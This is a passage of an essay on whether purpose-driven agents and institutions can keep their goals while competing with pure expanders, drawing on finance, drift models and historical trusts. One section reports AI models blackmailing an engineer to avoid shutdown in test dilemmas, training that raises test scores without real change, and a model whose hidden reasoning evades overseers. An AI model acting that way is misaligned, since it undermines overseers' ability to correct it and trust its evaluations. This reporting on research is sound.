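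Punishment is less useful against a rival that breaks no rules. A pure expander might just work harder and give up everything except growth. If the majority has a rule against attacking anyone who has done no wrong, it can't stop such a rival without breaking that rule or broadening what it counts as a wrong. Bostrom's tax might avoid this problem, since most people accept that a government may tax those who have committed no crime.

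### Agents who mind causing suffering

Concern about suffering may be a particular handicap in a race to settle space. The *disvalue penalty* is how much harm, by its own standards, an agent would be responsible for if it achieved as much good as it could. An agent that objects to nothing has a penalty of zero and never has to choose between moving faster and doing less harm.

Suppose one group wants to create happy lives and avoid suffering, while its rival only wants to build monuments. If the first group expands as fast as it can, it gains 100 units of value but causes 30 units of suffering, so it values the result at 70. If it expands carefully, it gains 80 and causes 6, for a total of 74. So it expands carefully, and its rival takes the territory it leaves. If this happens throughout the race, the groups that care least about suffering will tend to end up with the most territory. People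 who take the argument seriously call this the "upside-focused colonist curse".

Much of the suffering that the first group wants to prevent would take place during the race, so it would not be prevented if the group expanded as fast as its rival and addressed suffering only afterward. Shulman's Eudaimonians defer their plans for happy lives in a similar way, and even those who accept the curse think that selection against a wish for happy lives may be very weak. But during the race, settlers may fight one another, use minds that can suffer to do the work of settlement, or run simulations that contain such minds. A group that cares about suffering also has more to lose if its values drift or someone sabotages its plans, because a small change to technology for making happy minds could make it produce miserable ones. The group would want to spend some resources on preventing this from the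 beginning.

Joining the faster group and arguing for caution from the inside is not easy either. The members who argue hardest slow the project down, which gives the others a reason to remove them, and the remaining members are likely to be those who complain least.

But the example leaves out what the rival does with the territory it gains. If the rival would cause 6 units of suffering there, careful expansion is worth only 68 to the first group, and racing becomes the better choice. A group that minds all suffering equally, whoever causes it, may therefore expand as fast as anyone. The curse applies more strongly to people who feel worse about suffering they cause than about suffering they fail to prevent, as many people do. Racing lets the group keep its territory and its values, but it causes 30 units of the suffering the group wanted to avoid, so the result is worse by those values.

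The penalty depends on how much suffering fast expansion requires, which nobody has estimated. If machines that feel nothing work as well as minds that suffer, the penalty could be close to zero. The people most opposed to suffering might also prefer an empty universe to one full of misery. If they could trigger vacuum decay, they could end the contest even if faster expanders outcompeted them.

### The cost of stopping to think

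Carlsmith's remaining case is an agent that gains an advantage by being less reflective or less cautious than others. It may adopt a method that causes a great deal of suffering without considering that suffering, though it would have objected if it had. So the agent succeeds partly because of a mistake by its own standards, and selection favours the mistake.

How long an agent should reflect on its purpose before acting depends on how likely it is to be wrong and how fast its rivals grow. Suppose an agent believes there is a 30 per cent chance that its purpose is wrong, which would make everything it does worthless. If it acts now, it can expect 70 per cent of the value it would get with the right purpose. Suppose also that it could find the right purpose by reflecting, but would stop growing while a rival kept growing at 5 per cent a year. After five years of reflection, its size relative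 to the rival would be 78 per cent of what it would have been, so reflecting would be better than acting immediately. After ten years, the figure would be 61 per cent, and acting immediately would be better. The break-even point is about seven years.

An agent can avoid this loss if it can grow and think at the same time. For example, a civilisation can debate the meaning of life for centuries while its investments earn the same return as everyone else's.

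The difficulty arises when growth requires an irrevocable decision. A civilisation may be unable to recall probes it has launched, or to stop settlers in a distant system from doing something terrible. Creating a new kind of mind or starting a war raises the same problem. The agent has to decide whether such a step is acceptable before taking it, and by then a less thoughtful rival has already acted. If everyone pauses, each agent's share stays the same, so agents who all want time to think have good reason to agree to a pause, but a rival that never wants to think has no such reason.

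### What investors pay for avoiding "sin" stocks

Few people have measured how much it costs to act on a moral value, but many investors refuse to own shares in companies they consider immoral, and their returns can be compared with those of other investors. Hong and Kacperczyk (2009), in *The price of sin*, studied American companies that make alcohol or tobacco or run gambling businesses. Between 1965 and 2006, shares in these companies earned 0.26 percentage points a month more than shares in comparable companies, after adjusting for four standard influences on returns. A second method gave 0.29 points. Tobacco shares might distort the result, because they carried the risk of huge lawsuits, which may have ended better than investors had feared. Without tobacco, the difference was 0.21 points a month, or about 2.5 per cent a year. The difference was similar in Canada and seven large European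 markets, though the evidence there was statistically weaker.

Hong and Kacperczyk explain the difference partly by who avoids these shares. Institutions that the public can easily embarrass, such as pension funds, universities and religious organisations, tend to hold fewer of them, while mutual funds and hedge funds show no clear reluctance. When many buyers stay away, the price falls, and those who buy get the same profits for less money. If a share pays 5 dollars a year, a buyer who pays 100 dollars earns 5 per cent, while one who pays 85 dollars earns almost 5.9 per cent. Hong and Kacperczyk found that sin companies were valued about 15 to 20 per cent lower, relative to measures such as profits, than similar companies. Companies that anger the public also face a greater risk of lawsuits, and investors want a higher return for bearing that risk.

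Excluding these companies costs an investor much less than 2.5 per cent a year, because they make up only a small part of the market. If they are 3 per cent of an ordinary portfolio, leaving them out lowers the annual return by about 0.075 percentage points. After a century, an investor who excludes them is 93 per cent as rich as an otherwise identical rival who doesn't, and after 1,000 years 47 per cent as rich.

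This extrapolation is probably too pessimistic if the boycott itself causes the higher return. As scrupulous investors become a smaller part of the market, their boycott affects prices less, so the extra return shrinks and they fall behind more slowly. A rare scruple may therefore cost investors less than a common one, at least in a market where others are free to buy what they refuse.

Other estimates of the difference vary widely. *Social Screens and Systematic Investor Boycott Risk* reviews several, including one study's finding that sin stocks returned 19 per cent a year between 1970 and 2007, compared with just under 8 per cent for the market, and another's that socially accepted shares did 2.6 per cent a year worse than shunned ones between 1991 and 2007. The first figure is a raw comparison with the market, so it is weak evidence of how much morality contributed to the difference.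 Sin stocks continued to do well from 2009 to 2018.

But a boycott may not explain the higher returns on sin stocks. Swedroe's *Sin Stocks Are Profitable* describes tests by Richey, who found an unexplained extra return of between 2.5 and 2.9 per cent a year when he used older models of share prices. The figure fell to 0.1 per cent when he used a model that also accounts for companies' profitability and investment. Richey concluded that sin stocks do well because the companies are more profitable than average and waste less on investment.

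If he is right, an investor who excludes sin stocks such as tobacco can avoid most of the loss by buying more shares in other profitable companies that spend cautiously. More generally, people lose little by obeying a side constraint when a permitted method works almost as well as the forbidden one. Shares have many close substitutes, but a lie that wins a war may have none, so the small loss from avoiding sin stocks is weak evidence about how much someone would lose by refusing to lie.

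Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, has calculated how excluding companies on ethical grounds affected its return. According to its figures for the 12 years to 2017, reported by Portfolio Adviser, excluding companies for their products, such as tobacco and certain weapons, lowered the return by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Excluding companies for their conduct, such as corruption or serious environmental damage, raised it by about 0.04 points a year. One plausible reason is that misconduct tends to cost companies money.

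*Shocks to firms' costs of capital?*, a 2025 study of companies that the fund had excluded on ethical grounds, provides contrary evidence. It found that these companies earned 5 per cent more than standard models predict, and that the extra return was zero for companies whose exclusion the fund had revoked. The fund's decisions alone were not enough to produce effects this large. Other investors may have been avoiding the same companies, or the companies may have differed in a way the models don't account for.

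Scruples can also protect the wealth of those who hold them. According to Responsible Investor's *NBIM takes 1.3% hit for ethical investments*, the fund's managers accepted a loss of 1.3 per cent from exclusions but said the policy maintained the fund's legitimacy. That legitimacy could be worth far more than the loss, because the fund belongs to the Norwegian public, and voters who became ashamed of it might be less willing to leave so much money invested.

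But legitimacy at home can conflict with safety abroad. On 7 November 2025, the finance ministry suspended the power of the fund's ethics council to recommend exclusions, according to the Norwegian government's *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*. More than half of the fund's investments are in the United States, and Devdiscourse's *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad* links the decision to the risk that ethical choices popular in Norway could weaken the fund's position elsewhere. The Norwegian government also acknowledged in *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026) that others might see the fund as a foreign policy tool and react accordingly.

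NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) summarises the permanent changes that an expert committee proposed in October 2026. Under the proposal, the central bank, which manages the fund, would normally try to influence a company before excluding it. The fund would still avoid makers of nuclear weapons, except those based in allied countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, so several American and European defence companies could return to the portfolio. The committee's reasons included the changed security situation and the importance of NATO's nuclear deterrent. The fund could have borne a cost of 0.1 percentage points a year for centuries, but its rules came under pressure after about two decades, partly because Norway depends on powerful allies.

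## Keeping goals unchanged while competing

Norway is openly reconsidering its fund's ethical rules, and voters can object. Goals can also change without anybody deciding to change them. Value drift is a change in final values that the earlier agent, lineage or institution did not choose. If a family saves for 500 years to build a cathedral, and the heirs who control the money want something else, deferring the spending has failed even though the fortune is intact.

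An agent's final values can drift if a copy contains errors, a successor has values of its own, or the agent comes to want something for its own sake that it once wanted only as a means.

### Copying errors

A human child has around 70 genetic mutations that neither parent had. In his 2012 post, Shulman argued that machines could copy their goals far more faithfully, because a computer can store the same data several times, compare the copies and correct any that differ. He expected this to make important mutations many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things, but did not calculate how rare.

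Finnveden has estimated how much extra storage this would take. At the failure rate he used for ordinary computer memory, each bit has a chance p of about 1.5 in 100 billion of flipping on any given day, and only a 0.4 per cent chance of never flipping in a billion years. Errors become much rarer if the computer stores several copies of each bit and resets them all once a day to the majority value, because an error then survives only if most of the copies flip on the same day. With three copies, the daily chance of this is about 3p², and a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) would still pick up a million or more errors in a billion years. With five copies, the chance is about 10p³, and the petabyte has a 99.99 per cent chance of picking up none.

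Earthquakes and careless staff can destroy a whole machine, so Finnveden also assumed five sites, each with a 0.1 per cent chance per day of losing its data. If the other sites replace lost data within a day, there is a 99.96 per cent chance that the five sites never all lose it at once. Keeping five copies at each of five sites takes 25 times as much storage as keeping one copy.

Protecting all of a civilisation's data like this would be what Finnveden calls "a big fitness hit", but protecting a few crucial files would take few resources. Shulman guessed that a probe's final instructions would take up one part in a billion of its memory, so even 25 copies would take up only 25 parts in a billion.

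The calculation is valid only if the failures are independent. A fault in the program that compares the copies could corrupt all of them, and so could an enemy with access to every site. If a disaster destroyed all five sites at once every ten million years on average, the data would have almost no chance of lasting a billion years. The scheme also needs people or machines to supply power and replace old hardware throughout that time.

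### How a rare error can take over

Very rare errors still matter if they help the copies that carry them. Suppose that in each generation a fraction m of copies turn into pure expanders, and that these then grow faster than the rest by s per generation. Let r be the number of pure expanders for every agent that still has the original values. New errors add m to r in each generation, and the pure expanders' faster growth adds s·r, so

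dr/dt = m + s·r

If there are no pure expanders at the start, this gives

r = (m/s)(exp(s·t) − 1)

While r is small, it is almost the same as the pure expanders' share of the population, which is r/(1 + r).

If m is one in a million and s is 1 per cent, pure expanders make up about 0.02 per cent of the population after 100 generations. With so few drifted agents, anyone who inspected the population then might conclude that the copying was going well. The pure expanders' share is about 1.5 per cent after 500 generations, passes half after about 920, and reaches 99 per cent after about 1,380.

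More accurate copying delays this less than one might expect. The time until pure expanders make up half of the population is

ln(1 + s/m) / s

Making errors a thousand times rarer lets the original values keep their majority for only about 690 more generations, because it delays the first drifted copies without slowing their growth. Reducing the pure expanders' advantage from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent helps far more, extending that majority to about 6,900 generations.

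But the equation allows fractions of an agent, whereas a real population has either no pure expanders or at least one. If a lineage makes ten billion copies and one in a million drifts, about 10,000 copies will drift. If one in 10¹⁵ drifts, the chance that any copy drifts is only about 1 in 100,000. Digital data can probably be copied this accurately, though genes cannot. Shulman's claim therefore matters most where errors are so rare that none ever happens.

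The model's assumption about errors is also pessimistic, since most random changes to a complicated machine damage it. Finnveden suggests that errors in a future civilisation might split it into competing factions that a united enemy could easily conquer, much as cancer rarely benefits an animal. In that case, a civilisation that did not care about value drift would have nearly as much reason to prevent errors as one that did, so prevention would put nobody at a disadvantage.

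Pure expanders do have one lasting advantage, which is that selection keeps their goal intact without using any of their resources. A copy that loses its wish to expand falls behind the others and remains rare. A copy of an agent that wants happy people doesn't fall behind when it loses that wish, so somebody has to find the error.

### Successors with values of their own

An agent that wants to improve cannot rely on exact copies. A family needs children, a foundation needs new staff, and a machine's designers eventually want a better one. These successors are meant to differ from the original, so nobody can check them by comparing the two bit by bit.

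Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI, roughly AI that can do the work people do, would make it technically possible to preserve detailed values and pursue them for millions of years or longer. Assadi gives several reasons why such systems could keep their goals stable. Human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, whereas an AI system need not age. Its owners can also duplicate it, and can restore an earlier version if its goals have drifted. Assadi adds that treatments that stopped ageing would let human leaders stay in office indefinitely without successors, though a leader's values might still change over a thousand years.

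*AGI and Lock-In* is about what is possible, not what is likely. It suggests that people could probably learn to give AI systems the goals they chose, given enough time and effort, but does not predict that they will. Finnveden agrees that competition between several powers could prevent values from being fixed in practice, but he sees a real chance that one institution will come to dominate, that rivals will set up a stable compromise, or that defence will be easy enough for each to remain stable alone. The argument therefore gives little reassurance about a contest with none of these features.

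Goals would be easiest to keep stable if a system stored them in a file separate from everything it learned. Its owners would then only need to protect the file. Assadi points out that if future systems resemble large versions of present ones, their code may be no easier for them to understand or change than human brains are for humans.

Even a perfectly preserved statement of goals needs interpretation. Suppose a founder instructs later generations to make people happy, and one of them learns to run minds on computers. It would be unclear from the instruction whether a mind that exists for ten seconds counts as a person, or whether a thousand identical copies count as a thousand people, so two successors could both follow it sincerely and fill the galaxy with very different things.

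Current AI systems offer some evidence about how hard it is to give a successor the values one wants. Models from the company Anthropic had sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained one of these models on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, and its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also gave good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people about their own dilemmas, worked at least as well on the test and better on a broader assessment.

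Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on cases similar to the test could raise the score without improving results on separate audits. So a successor may pass a test of its values without having those values. But some of the improvements lasted when the models were trained further for other purposes, which is weak evidence that values can survive a change in abilities.

Checking may also become harder as successors improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's newest models is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An overseer who relies on reading that reasoning will miss more. These findings show the limits of present methods, but a civilisation with thousands of years to work on the problem might do much better.

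### When competition changes what agents want

Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Competition could do this by changing what the competitors value. If they later get a chance to stop competing and choose their future, they will choose it based on the altered values. Deferral would then have failed, even though everyone reached the point where they could safely spend their resources.

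Assadi's example is a population of digital minds that can copy themselves and edit the copies to do their jobs better. Later versions might concentrate for longer, enjoy work more, or be more afraid of doing it badly. Each change could be a sensible improvement to one worker, so the changes could add up to a large shift in the population's goals that nobody chose.

According to Assadi, three things could prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants, or the competitors could agree to avoid them. If neither happened, a strong defensive advantage could let each group ignore its rivals. The chance that all three are missing is a lower bound on the chance of an evolutionary future. Suppose someone thinks a world government is 30 per cent likely, strong coordination is 30 per cent likely without one, and a strong defensive advantage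 is 40 per cent likely without either. The bound is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 29 per cent.

Assadi recommends no particular numbers, and the bound holds only if values cannot prevail when all three conditions fail. Even an agent that keeps its goals intact through any amount of competition cannot act on them without falling behind unless the competition eventually eases. A defender of deferral therefore needs more than accurate copying of goals to answer Assadi.

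Goal preservation matters more if security comes late. Assadi gives the example of some Andaman islanders in the Indian Ocean, who kept their way of life because farmers long had no ships that could reach them. Distance in space might eventually protect settlers in the same way. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies so far apart that none can affect another.

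Whether the original values last that long depends on the number of generations. Suppose agents have to wait 30 billion years, with the same error rate and advantage as in the model above. With a new generation every 100 million years, there are 300 generations, and pure expanders make up only about 0.2 per cent of the population at the end. With one every ten million years, there are 3,000, and almost no agents with the original values are left.

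Recent history may make values look safer than they are. A practice that gives an advantage at one level of technology may not give one at the next, and Assadi suggests that technology has lately changed too fast for selection to take full effect at any one level. If technology stops improving, selection will have enough time to do so, and a small growth advantage will have longer to spread. But agents will then have no further reason to design new successors and can go back to making exact copies, so the danger from successors is greatest during rapid progress.

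### Means that become ends

An agent's goals can also drift without the agent making any copies or successors. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill observed that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles". People want it for what it will buy. But many come to want it for itself, and their desire to own it can keep growing even as their desire for the things it could buy fades. Mill thought that people come to love power and fame in the same way. He believed that they also learn to love virtue through this process, so he did not think it was always bad.

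In 1937, the psychologist Gordon Allport used the term "functional autonomy" to describe how a motive that began as a means to something else can continue after the original reason has gone. His examples include a man who first went to sea to earn a living and still longs for the sea after becoming a rich banker, and a craftsman who keeps doing careful work although his income no longer depends on it.

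Mill's miser and Allport's sailor acquire new wants through habit and association, which don't require competition. The sailor's longing for the sea doesn't increase his profits as a banker. Competition matters because only some new wants help their holders grow. Carlsmith argues that an agent may gain an advantage whenever it starts to value money, power or growth for its own sake, so selection can favour each step towards becoming a pure expander.

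Competition can erode a goal in small steps. Suppose many families could each increase their wealth by 5 per cent a year if they spent nothing on good works, but each spends a tenth of its investable output on them. In one family, the heirs enjoy business a little more and spend 9 per cent. That family's wealth grows 0.05 percentage points a year faster, and after 1,000 years it is about 65 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been. If the family's branches vary too, one that spends 8 per cent will gain on the rest. No single generation gives up good works, but the families that care least about them end up with the most money.

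The advantage is smaller among agents that already defer all their spending. An agent that already invests everything won't have more to invest if it comes to love investment. It may gain in other ways, since it is less likely to stop too early and will burn things that others want to keep. The more immediate danger is that nobody notices the change. If the trustees of a cathedral fund postpone building for another 50 years, they may be patient or may have come to like managing a large fund, and their accounts would look the same either way.

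Hanson takes this reasoning to its limit in *On Evolved Values* (2021). Evolution selects for creatures that do whatever leaves them more descendants in the long run. Humans do this through a confused mix of habits and desires that they understand poorly. Hanson predicts that, after enough evolution, our descendants will know that what they value is having more descendants. A simple, general goal would help them work out what to do in new and varied surroundings, where old habits may mislead. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

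The prediction covers artificial as well as biological descendants, and Hanson does not think social rules would prevent it from coming true. If a government decides who may reproduce, or a mob punishes anyone who breaks its norms, selection will favour those who are good at winning the government's or the mob's approval. They would seek approval as a means of reproducing, just as a deferring agent treats growth as a means to something else.

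Hanson also warns against mistaking the spread of a cause for success. Someone who loves purple might persuade many people to use more of it. But if the habits and abilities that led to this campaign reproduce more slowly than competing ones, fewer people will eventually promote purple, and its use will decline. Similarly, a generation of altruists could build useful bridges everywhere but leave fewer altruists to build the next ones.

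Hanson's argument leaves room for deferral because he claims only that evolved creatures will have beliefs and values that produce roughly the same behaviour as a wish for many descendants, in the environments that shaped them. An agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people, and understands that it must first expand, behaves the same way until it begins to spend its resources. Its goal can also be simple and general. Selection on behaviour therefore cannot easily favour one over the other, so there is no strong reason to expect the deferring agent to disappear.

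Hanson's conclusion is more plausible if competition lasts a very long time. A deferring agent must judge when it is safe to stop competing, and will sometimes be wrong, whereas an agent that values descendants directly never faces that decision. Even a small rate of such mistakes would add up over enough generations. Hanson later added that there may be many equilibria, including some in which maximising reproduction also maximises other values, but he thinks the conditions for them may be hard to maintain.

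### Guarding against drift

Mill's miser probably never made plans to avoid becoming a miser. An agent that understands the danger of coming to love growth for its own sake can plan against it, and has the same reason to do so as Omohundro's chess robot has to resist an interest in checkers. If the agent comes to love growth, there will be less of what it now wants, such as happy people or cathedrals.

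An agent could keep an unaltered copy of its earlier self and require that copy's approval for major decisions, or restore an earlier version at regular intervals. It could also occasionally spend a little on its purpose to check that it is still willing to. If it would otherwise grow by 5 per cent a year and spends a thousandth of its investable output on this, after 1,000 years it will be about 95 per cent as large as a rival that never does.

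An earlier self may not understand the decisions it has to judge. Someone from 1800 could not tell whether a piece of financial software served their aims without learning a great deal about the modern world, and that learning might change their aims. If they refused to learn, they could only approve or reject the software blindly.

Not every change in values is drift. An agent may want to discover its mistakes, and freezing its opinions would prevent that. Finnveden suggests that a civilisation could make its reflection more reliable by repeating it under many different conditions and having a variety of people and AI systems review the arguments. This might expose a conclusion that depended on an error or clever rhetoric, but it would not help if all the reviewers shared the same weakness.

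A civilisation could instead stop all reasoning that might lead to drift. Finnveden describes an arrangement in which most AI systems do narrow jobs, a few work on technology, and none does anything that resembles ethics or philosophy. He says this seems like a bad idea. It may also be unworkable, because deciding how to use a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions.

### What goal preservation costs

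Storing a goal takes few resources, but checking that people or machines still pursue it uses resources repeatedly. The limit on checking is the same as for process values. An agent that would otherwise grow by 5 per cent a year can devote only about a five-hundredth of its investable output to checks if it is to finish a 1,000-year contest 90 per cent as large as its rival.

Inspection can even bring forward the takeover it is meant to prevent. In the drift model, pure expanders reach half of the population after about 920 generations without inspection. If careful inspection makes errors a thousand times rarer but lowers growth by half a percentage point per generation, copies that have drifted avoid this loss because they no longer inspect. Their advantage rises from 1 to 1.5 per cent, and they reach half of the population after about 1,100 generations. If inspection lowers growth by a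 full point, their advantage is 2 per cent and they reach half after about 840 generations, sooner than with no inspection.

Removing drifted copies works much better than making them rarer. Suppose each pure expander has a 2 per cent chance per generation of being caught and shut down. This is more than its growth advantage of 1 per cent, so the number of pure expanders for each original agent levels off at

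m / (0.02 − 0.01)

which is one in 10,000 if m is one in a million. The original values can then keep almost the whole population indefinitely. But somebody has to be near enough to catch the drifted copies. A government might manage this within one solar system, but Hanson's colonists, once they had scattered at high speed, would be beyond its reach.

Caution also slows adaptation. Suppose a new design would raise growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, and an agent spends ten years checking that the design will not change its goals. A rival that adopts the design at once grows about 1 per cent larger than the cautious agent in that time. After 20 such improvements, the cautious agent is 82 per cent as large as its rival. This loss is modest if the checks work, but it would be much larger if each design took a century to understand.

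Refusing a useful successor altogether can be worse. Suppose each new design makes a lineage 10 per cent larger but has a 5 per cent chance of having different values, which would make everything the lineage later does worthless to the original agent. Accepting one successor is a good bet, since it multiplies the expected value by 0.95 × 1.1, or about 1.05. Accepting 20 in a row leaves the lineage 6.7 times as large, with a 36 per cent chance that it still has its original values. An agent that refuses all 20 keeps its values, but ends up 15 per cent as large as a rival that accepts them.

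An agent that wants to maximise its expected result should take the whole series of bets, even though it will probably lose its values. If many agents with the same aim take the bets separately, about a third of them should succeed, and together they will do better than if they had all refused. A lineage that cares about certainty, or that is the only one with its values, has much more reason to refuse. It could also spend resources on reducing the risk. If better testing cut the chance of drift with each successor from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the values would survive 20 successors 82 per cent of the time.

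Rivals who do not mind what their successors want can avoid most of this effort. They can adopt each design as soon as it works, without keeping old versions or asking their permission. But they still have to make their successors cooperate. If a company let every branch pursue whatever its managers wanted, the branches might soon be competing with one another. Finnveden's point about squabbling factions also applies here, so indifferent rivals save only the effort beyond what good organisation requires.

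Agents without rivals might also be tempted to economise. One reader asked Finnveden whether a world government would accept some risk of drift if this gave it ten times as much storage in the meantime. He replied that such a government would be extremely rich either way. If its wants were modest, it could satisfy them and still spend heavily on preventing disasters. If they were unlimited, it would not want to lose the resources of space to somebody with other goals. He made an exception for governments that discount the future or are not very concerned about the most likely kinds of drift.

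The only other solution Hanson sees is to stop evolution or slow it to a crawl. This would require a strong government over the whole civilisation, and would protect its values only until it met aliens who had kept competing. He also fears that a civilisation that prevented all change would slowly decay, keeping its values while losing influence. Assadi shares Carlsmith's fear of tyranny, and adds that a world government would have no rivals to punish it for stagnating. Hanson does not think stopping evolution is worth the drawbacks, but he says he has long been used to the idea that distant descendants will be weird. People who care more about their descendants' values would have reason to accept greater drawbacks to keep those values from changing.

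## The record of trusts, foundations and religious orders that saved for a purpose

People have often set aside money to be used for a purpose after their deaths. Few of these funds had a rival that would take whatever they failed to earn, so we can learn less from them about competition than about whether human institutions can keep both a fortune and its purpose for centuries.

### Benjamin Franklin's two bequests

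In 1784 the French mathematician Charles-Joseph Mathon de la Cour joked that Benjamin Franklin would want to invest money for hundreds of years and then spend it on utopian projects. Franklin was amused and took up the idea, according to the *Investing to give report* (2020) by Founders Pledge, which advises donors. When he died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia.

*The Franklin Trust* (Vierling, 1923) reprints Franklin's instructions. Two friends had once lent Franklin the money to set up as a printer, and he wanted to help other young tradesmen in the same way. Each city would lend his money at 5 per cent a year to married craftsmen under 25 who had served an apprenticeship and could find two people to guarantee the loan. Borrowers would repay a tenth of the principal each year, and the managers would lend it out again.

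Franklin expected each fund to reach £131,000 after 100 years. The city would then spend £100,000 on public works, such as bridges and baths, and lend out the rest for another century, by which time he expected it to have grown to £4,061,000. The city would get about a quarter of that and the state the remainder, to spend as they liked. He admitted that he had perhaps flattered himself "with a vain Fancy".

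Boston's fund held about $383,000 after the first century, whereas Franklin had forecast the equivalent of about $638,000. It had grown by 4.5 per cent a year instead of 5, which left it 40 per cent short. In 1894 the managers paid out about $329,000 and left about $102,000 invested. By 1990 this had grown to roughly $4.5 million, or by about 4 per cent a year. Franklin's forecast for that date was equivalent to nearly $20 million at the old exchange rate. Prices in the United States rose roughly fifteenfold between 1894 and 1990, so the money's purchasing power only about tripled.

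Philadelphia's fund did worse than Boston's, holding about $2 million in 1990 according to Billy Penn (2023), though Founders Pledge gives slightly higher figures for both cities. *Benjamin Franklin's 'Penny Saved' Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities* (Woltman, 1990) reported only $520,000 for Philadelphia, which matches the city's share after the state took the rest.

The main reason for the difference seems to be management. O.Henry's *Follow the Money*, a review of a book about the bequests, describes how the treasurer of Philadelphia's fund bought shares in the city's gas works in 1838, which slowed the fund's growth and made it a tool of patronage. Boston's manager deposited much of the money with a life insurance company in 1827, where it earned interest without depending on young craftsmen. BenefitsPRO's *The Tale of Two Trusts* (2017) quotes a Boston banker who credited his city's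 success to "keeping the politicians out". By 1890 Boston's fund was about three times as large as Philadelphia's, and half a century later it was five times as large. But neither city managed its fund well throughout. The 1990 figures put Boston's fund at only a little over twice the size of Philadelphia's, so Philadelphia's must have grown about 1.6 percentage points a year faster over the last 50 years.

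Both payouts led to disputes. Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records* recounts that Franklin's heirs sued for the Boston money in 1891, and that a court later ruled that the city's aldermen had no authority over the fund. The new managers did not spend the first payout until 1907, when they built a technical school. Butterfield's *Franklin invents $6.5 million squabble* (1990) reported more arguments at the second payout. The Boston school claimed the whole $4.5 million under a 1958 law and, according to Mental Floss, won it in 1994 after several years in court.

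The final spending was reasonably close to what Franklin wanted. A school for industrial workers resembles his plan to help young tradesmen. In Philadelphia, the first payout helped create a science museum. The Franklin Institute's *Benjamin Franklin's Donor Story* records that the museum received another $850,000 from the second payout, towards a building campaign that included an IMAX cinema. Snopes' *Did Ben Franklin Leave $2,000 Each to Boston and Philadelphia?* describes how Pennsylvania divided its share among community foundations. Franklin had left the last payout unrestricted, so he would have had little reason to object.

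Franklin's plan to let the money grow for 200 years survived, but the loans he wanted it to fund in the meantime largely stopped. By the 1920s the apprenticeship system had almost disappeared, and Vierling found Boston's fund invested in insurance policies. The fund may even have grown faster because its managers gave up much of the lending.

Later attempts did less well. In 1936 the millionaire Jonathan Holdeen put $2.8 million into trusts, some of which would not pay out for as long as 1,000 years. Courts converted them into trusts that pay out every year. At 5 per cent a year for 1,000 years, $2.8 million would become about $4 × 10²⁷, so his plan would eventually have failed even if every judge had approved it.

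The estate of Wellington Burt, a Michigan timber magnate, lasted almost a century without scandal or confiscation. In *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?*, an online exchange with the economist Philip Trammell, the writer Gwern Branwen calculates that the estate still lost about 75 per cent of its real value, falling from the equivalent of $400 million to $100 million. Burt's money was for his descendants, not for charity, but its decline shows that a fund can miss out on long-run growth without anyone seizing it.

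### How poverty made the Cistercians rich

In 1098 a group of monks founded an abbey at Cîteaux in Burgundy to follow the Rule of St Benedict more strictly than other monasteries. They wanted a life of prayer, poverty and manual work. These monks, the Cistercians, refused many ordinary sources of monastic income, including tithes and rents. They farmed their own land with the help of lay brothers, who took vows and did most of the heavy labour.

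The Cistercians did not plan to accumulate wealth, but they ate plainly and worked hard, so they produced more than they used. They put the surplus into land, mills and sheep. The order grew from one house to more than 300 in about 55 years, or roughly 10 per cent a year. Part of this growth came from gifts of land and from absorbing existing monasteries, so it does not measure what their savings earned.

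Over the next two centuries, many abbeys came to live on the kinds of income the founders had rejected. Fewer lay brothers joined, and the monks leased out land they had once farmed directly. Some English abbeys sold their wool years in advance and fell into debt when disease struck their flocks. The sociologist Max Weber saw monastic history as a repeated struggle against the worldliness that wealth brings.

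Poverty and manual labour were process values, and the Cistercians acted on them from the beginning, so the order is not an example of deferral that failed. At first these values helped the order to grow, because they kept consumption low. The difficulty came later, when the order had wealth that it had no use for in pursuing its purpose.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to do far more good*, Trammell describes the same pattern in other medieval orders. An order would start out taking its vows of poverty seriously, but about 200 years later it would have palaces. Reformers then broke away to restore the old discipline, but the money stayed with the order they had left. The Cistercians had such a revival in the seventeenth century, at the abbey of La Trappe. This might count as a success for someone who cared only about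 preserving the founders' way of life, but it was a failure for someone who meant to use the wealth later, because the people who kept the founders' values no longer controlled the money.

### The Ford Foundation and the people it could hire

Henry Ford's son Edsel set up the Ford Foundation in 1936 with $25,000, for scientific, educational and charitable purposes and the public welfare. Most of its wealth came later from the family's gift of non-voting shares in the Ford Motor Company, which spared the family a heavy inheritance tax and let it keep control of the company. The foundation had no rule requiring it to save for a particular date, so its growth to about $16 billion in the early 2020s reflects the gift of shares more than patient saving.

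Henry Ford II, Edsel's son, resigned from the Ford Foundation's board at the end of 1976, after more than 30 years as a trustee. In his letter he called the foundation "a creature of capitalism" and complained that it was hard to find any recognition of this in its work. He thought the same of many universities the foundation supported.

Whether the Ford Foundation had drifted depends on what its purpose was. *In Defense of the Forever Foundation* welcomes the move of Ford and other old foundations towards more liberal causes, and notes that many conservatives dislike perpetual foundations for this reason. Ford's charter gives its purpose as "public welfare", which covers the causes both sides favour, so the foundation could make this move without breaking its charter. Franklin's bequest is easier to judge because he named sums, dates and borrowers.

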